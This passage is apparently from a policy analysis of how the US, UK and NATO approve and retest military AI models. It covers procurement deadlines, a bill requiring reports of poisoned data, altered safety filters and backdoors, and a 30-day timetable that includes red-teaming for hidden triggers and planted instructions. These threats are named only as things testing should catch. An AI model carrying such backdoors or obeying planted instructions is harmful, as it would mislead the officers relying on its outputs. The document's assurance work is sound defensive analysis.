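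In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Much depends on the testing methods and baseline security practices that the memorandum orders officials to write.

### Which policies have appeared

Most of the documents were due in 2026, but few are visible from outside the government.

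| Due in 2026 | Document | Source of the deadline | Public status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | AI security policy for the whole department | Section 1512 | No public copy apparent |
| 16 June | Progress report on the contractor framework | Section 1513 | Goes to Congress; no public copy apparent |
| 31 August | Review of current AI security | Section 1512 | Goes to Congress; no public copy apparent |
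| 3 September | Revised Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | No public copy apparent |
| 3 September | Policy on AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | No public copy apparent |
| 3 October | Baseline security practices and standard test methods | NSPM-11 | Officials review them before any publication |

The Pentagon may have met some of these deadlines without telling the public. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on one related policy, guidance that took effect on 8 September. The guidance covers the use of AI to develop software, which is a different problem from checking a deployed model's outputs.

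No public US rule appears to require evidence for each result. Sections 1512 and 1513 require policies and practices, section 1533 requires assessments of models, and NSPM-11 requires control over changes. A headquarters could comply with all of them and still send its officers unsigned summaries. These texts do not prevent a programme from demanding more, and the simplest way to do so is to write the signed result record into the contract before choosing a supplier.

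### Bills before Congress

The defence bill for 2027 could add rules on autonomous weapons and AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its requirements for testing against enemies who adapt, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. The target-selection records would need signatures, like the result records described earlier, to be reliable evidence in an inquiry.

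The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers, but on that date it had not yet become law. Section 234 would create a pilot programme for software that automatically monitors the security of AI systems' data. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* includes an earlier proposal for a three-year Army pilot of the same technology. Such software could help protect the stored reports at headquarters, but not the summaries made from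 them.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, deals more directly with tampering. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require suppliers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report certain incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery. These include stolen weights, poisoned training data, and altered prompts, safety filters or update mechanisms. Suppliers would have seven days to report a newly found backdoor or other serious weakness. Congress would receive notice within a week of the supplier's first report.

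The reporting duty covers only frontier models that the secretary designates, so a small company that discovered poisoned data in the drone's detector would probably not have to report it. Another part of the bill would apply to the drone if it could fire on its own, and to any AI that supports lethal targeting. Before such a system went into use, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and had documented failure modes, fallback procedures and adequate logs. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June and appears to have gone no further.

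Some incident reporting will change even without the bill. In NSPM-12, the White House ordered new reporting standards for national security systems. The process has three steps of 60 days each and could take until 9 December. The standards bind government agencies and are not specific to AI.

### What to test again after an update

A changed hash shows that a file is different, but not whether the difference matters. Requiring every test after every change would discourage people from installing security fixes. The change plan should therefore specify in advance which tests to repeat for each type of change.

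| What changed | Tests to repeat | Earlier results that still count |
|---|---|---|
| A signing certificate | Whether every station accepts the new one | Everything else |
| A prompt or reporting threshold | Accuracy, missed objects, hidden instructions | Tests of keys, old messages and the display |
| The serving software or type of GPU | Attestation, recomputation, false alarms, speed | Accuracy, if a sample of outputs agrees |
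| The same weights stored in fewer bits | Accuracy, adversarial inputs, hidden triggers, recomputation | Tests of keys, old messages and the display |
| New weights from the same supplier | All tests of the model, and planted tampering with its outputs | Tests of keys, old messages and the display |
| A new supplier | Nearly everything | Tests of the radio link |

For autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already requires new tests after software changes, to confirm that safety features still work.

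The old version should stay approved until the new one has been shown to work. This conflicts with the rule that stops a drone from loading withdrawn models. If technicians raise the drone's minimum version number on the first day of the changeover, they cannot return to the old version if the new detector fails in fog. They should raise it only at the end of the changeover, and the ground stations should accept the hashes of both versions until then.

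### Can it be done in 30 days?

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry note that the strategy left how to do this to future guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law.

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of the headquarters' language model, and the servers and checking software stay the same. The accuracy test takes the most work. If 2% of the old model's summaries contained a serious error, testers would need to grade about 3,800 summaries from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. The old summaries already have grades, and grading the new ones at ten minutes each would take ten analysts eight working days.

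The false-alarm test needs less labour. At 25 seconds per summary, one pair of servers would take almost nine days to produce and check 29,956 summaries, and two pairs would take just over four. A possible timetable is:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check the supplier's signature, move the files to the classified network and record their hashes |
| 4–13 | Grade 3,800 summaries; run the false-alarm and planted-tampering tests |
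| 4–17 | Let a red team look for hidden triggers and try to plant instructions in reports |
| 18–24 | Run both versions on live reports, with officers seeing only the approved one |
| 25–28 | Review the evidence and decide |
| 29–30 | Sign the new manifest and send its hash to every station |

So 30 days is possible for this kind of update, but only if the analysts, test reports and spare servers are ready on the first day. The 30 days start when the model is released, not when the headquarters receives it, and they leave no time to deal with a serious fault. A first approval, with new hardware and untested checks, would take much longer.

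The target probably does not apply to the drone, because its small detector is not a frontier model. A month of test flights in July would also provide no evidence of how the new detector performs in snow, although testers could run it on frames stored from earlier winters.

### The argument over speed

The best argument for speed is Stanley's figure of 18 months to get an authority to operate. A language model approved on that schedule would be several versions out of date on its first day, and an enemy could be using a newer one. Delay can also make a system less secure, because a new version may fix known weaknesses. According to the January strategy, as quoted by Kraus, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Nguyen and Horowitz are less worried by NSPM-11 than many critics are. Nguyen, a former NSA official, reads it as requiring both speed and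 safeguards, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. But Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to test what it adopts. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. If each supplier released four models a year, testers would have 32 reviews to do that year, with two or three running at any time. Kane and Chaudhry add that troops will stop using a model if they discover its faults themselves, so rushed tests could slow adoption.

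Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it dates from 2025 and tested older models. They also say NSPM-11 sets a one-month deadline for new models, which it does not. They say it names no office responsible for assurance, but the White House assigned the test methods and security practices to named officials, including the director of the NSA. Their complaint about money is stronger, since the memorandum makes its planned AI test range depend on available funds.

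Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also criticises NSPM-11, describing it as a shift from governance first to adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what the secretary would do if the revision compressed testing. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to test more models in less time.

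The two sides disagree more than they need to, because a headquarters can adopt a new model for some tasks before others. Officers could use it for drafting and translation within 30 days, while the old version continues to rank targets until the longer tests are finished. The case for a fixed deadline is weakest where a wrong result could lead to a strike.

### The United Kingdom and NATO

The United Kingdom's main requirements are in one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, so it would clearly cover the headquarters model. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI, and assurance continues for as long as a system is in service. This avoids some of the gaps between the three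 American approvals. Like the American rules, however, JSP 936 is about approving and managing systems, and it does not appear to require a certificate for each result.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a common certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn NATO's principles, which include traceability and reliability, into practical checks. No final version appears to be public. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI.

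NATO members still approve their own weapons, so a NATO standard would not replace national decisions, but it could make them easier to share. NATO's data labels can already carry a signature, and an ally could use that signature to confirm that a detection came from a model British officials had approved. The ally would still have to find out what the British had tested. A common test report would save each country from asking again after every update.
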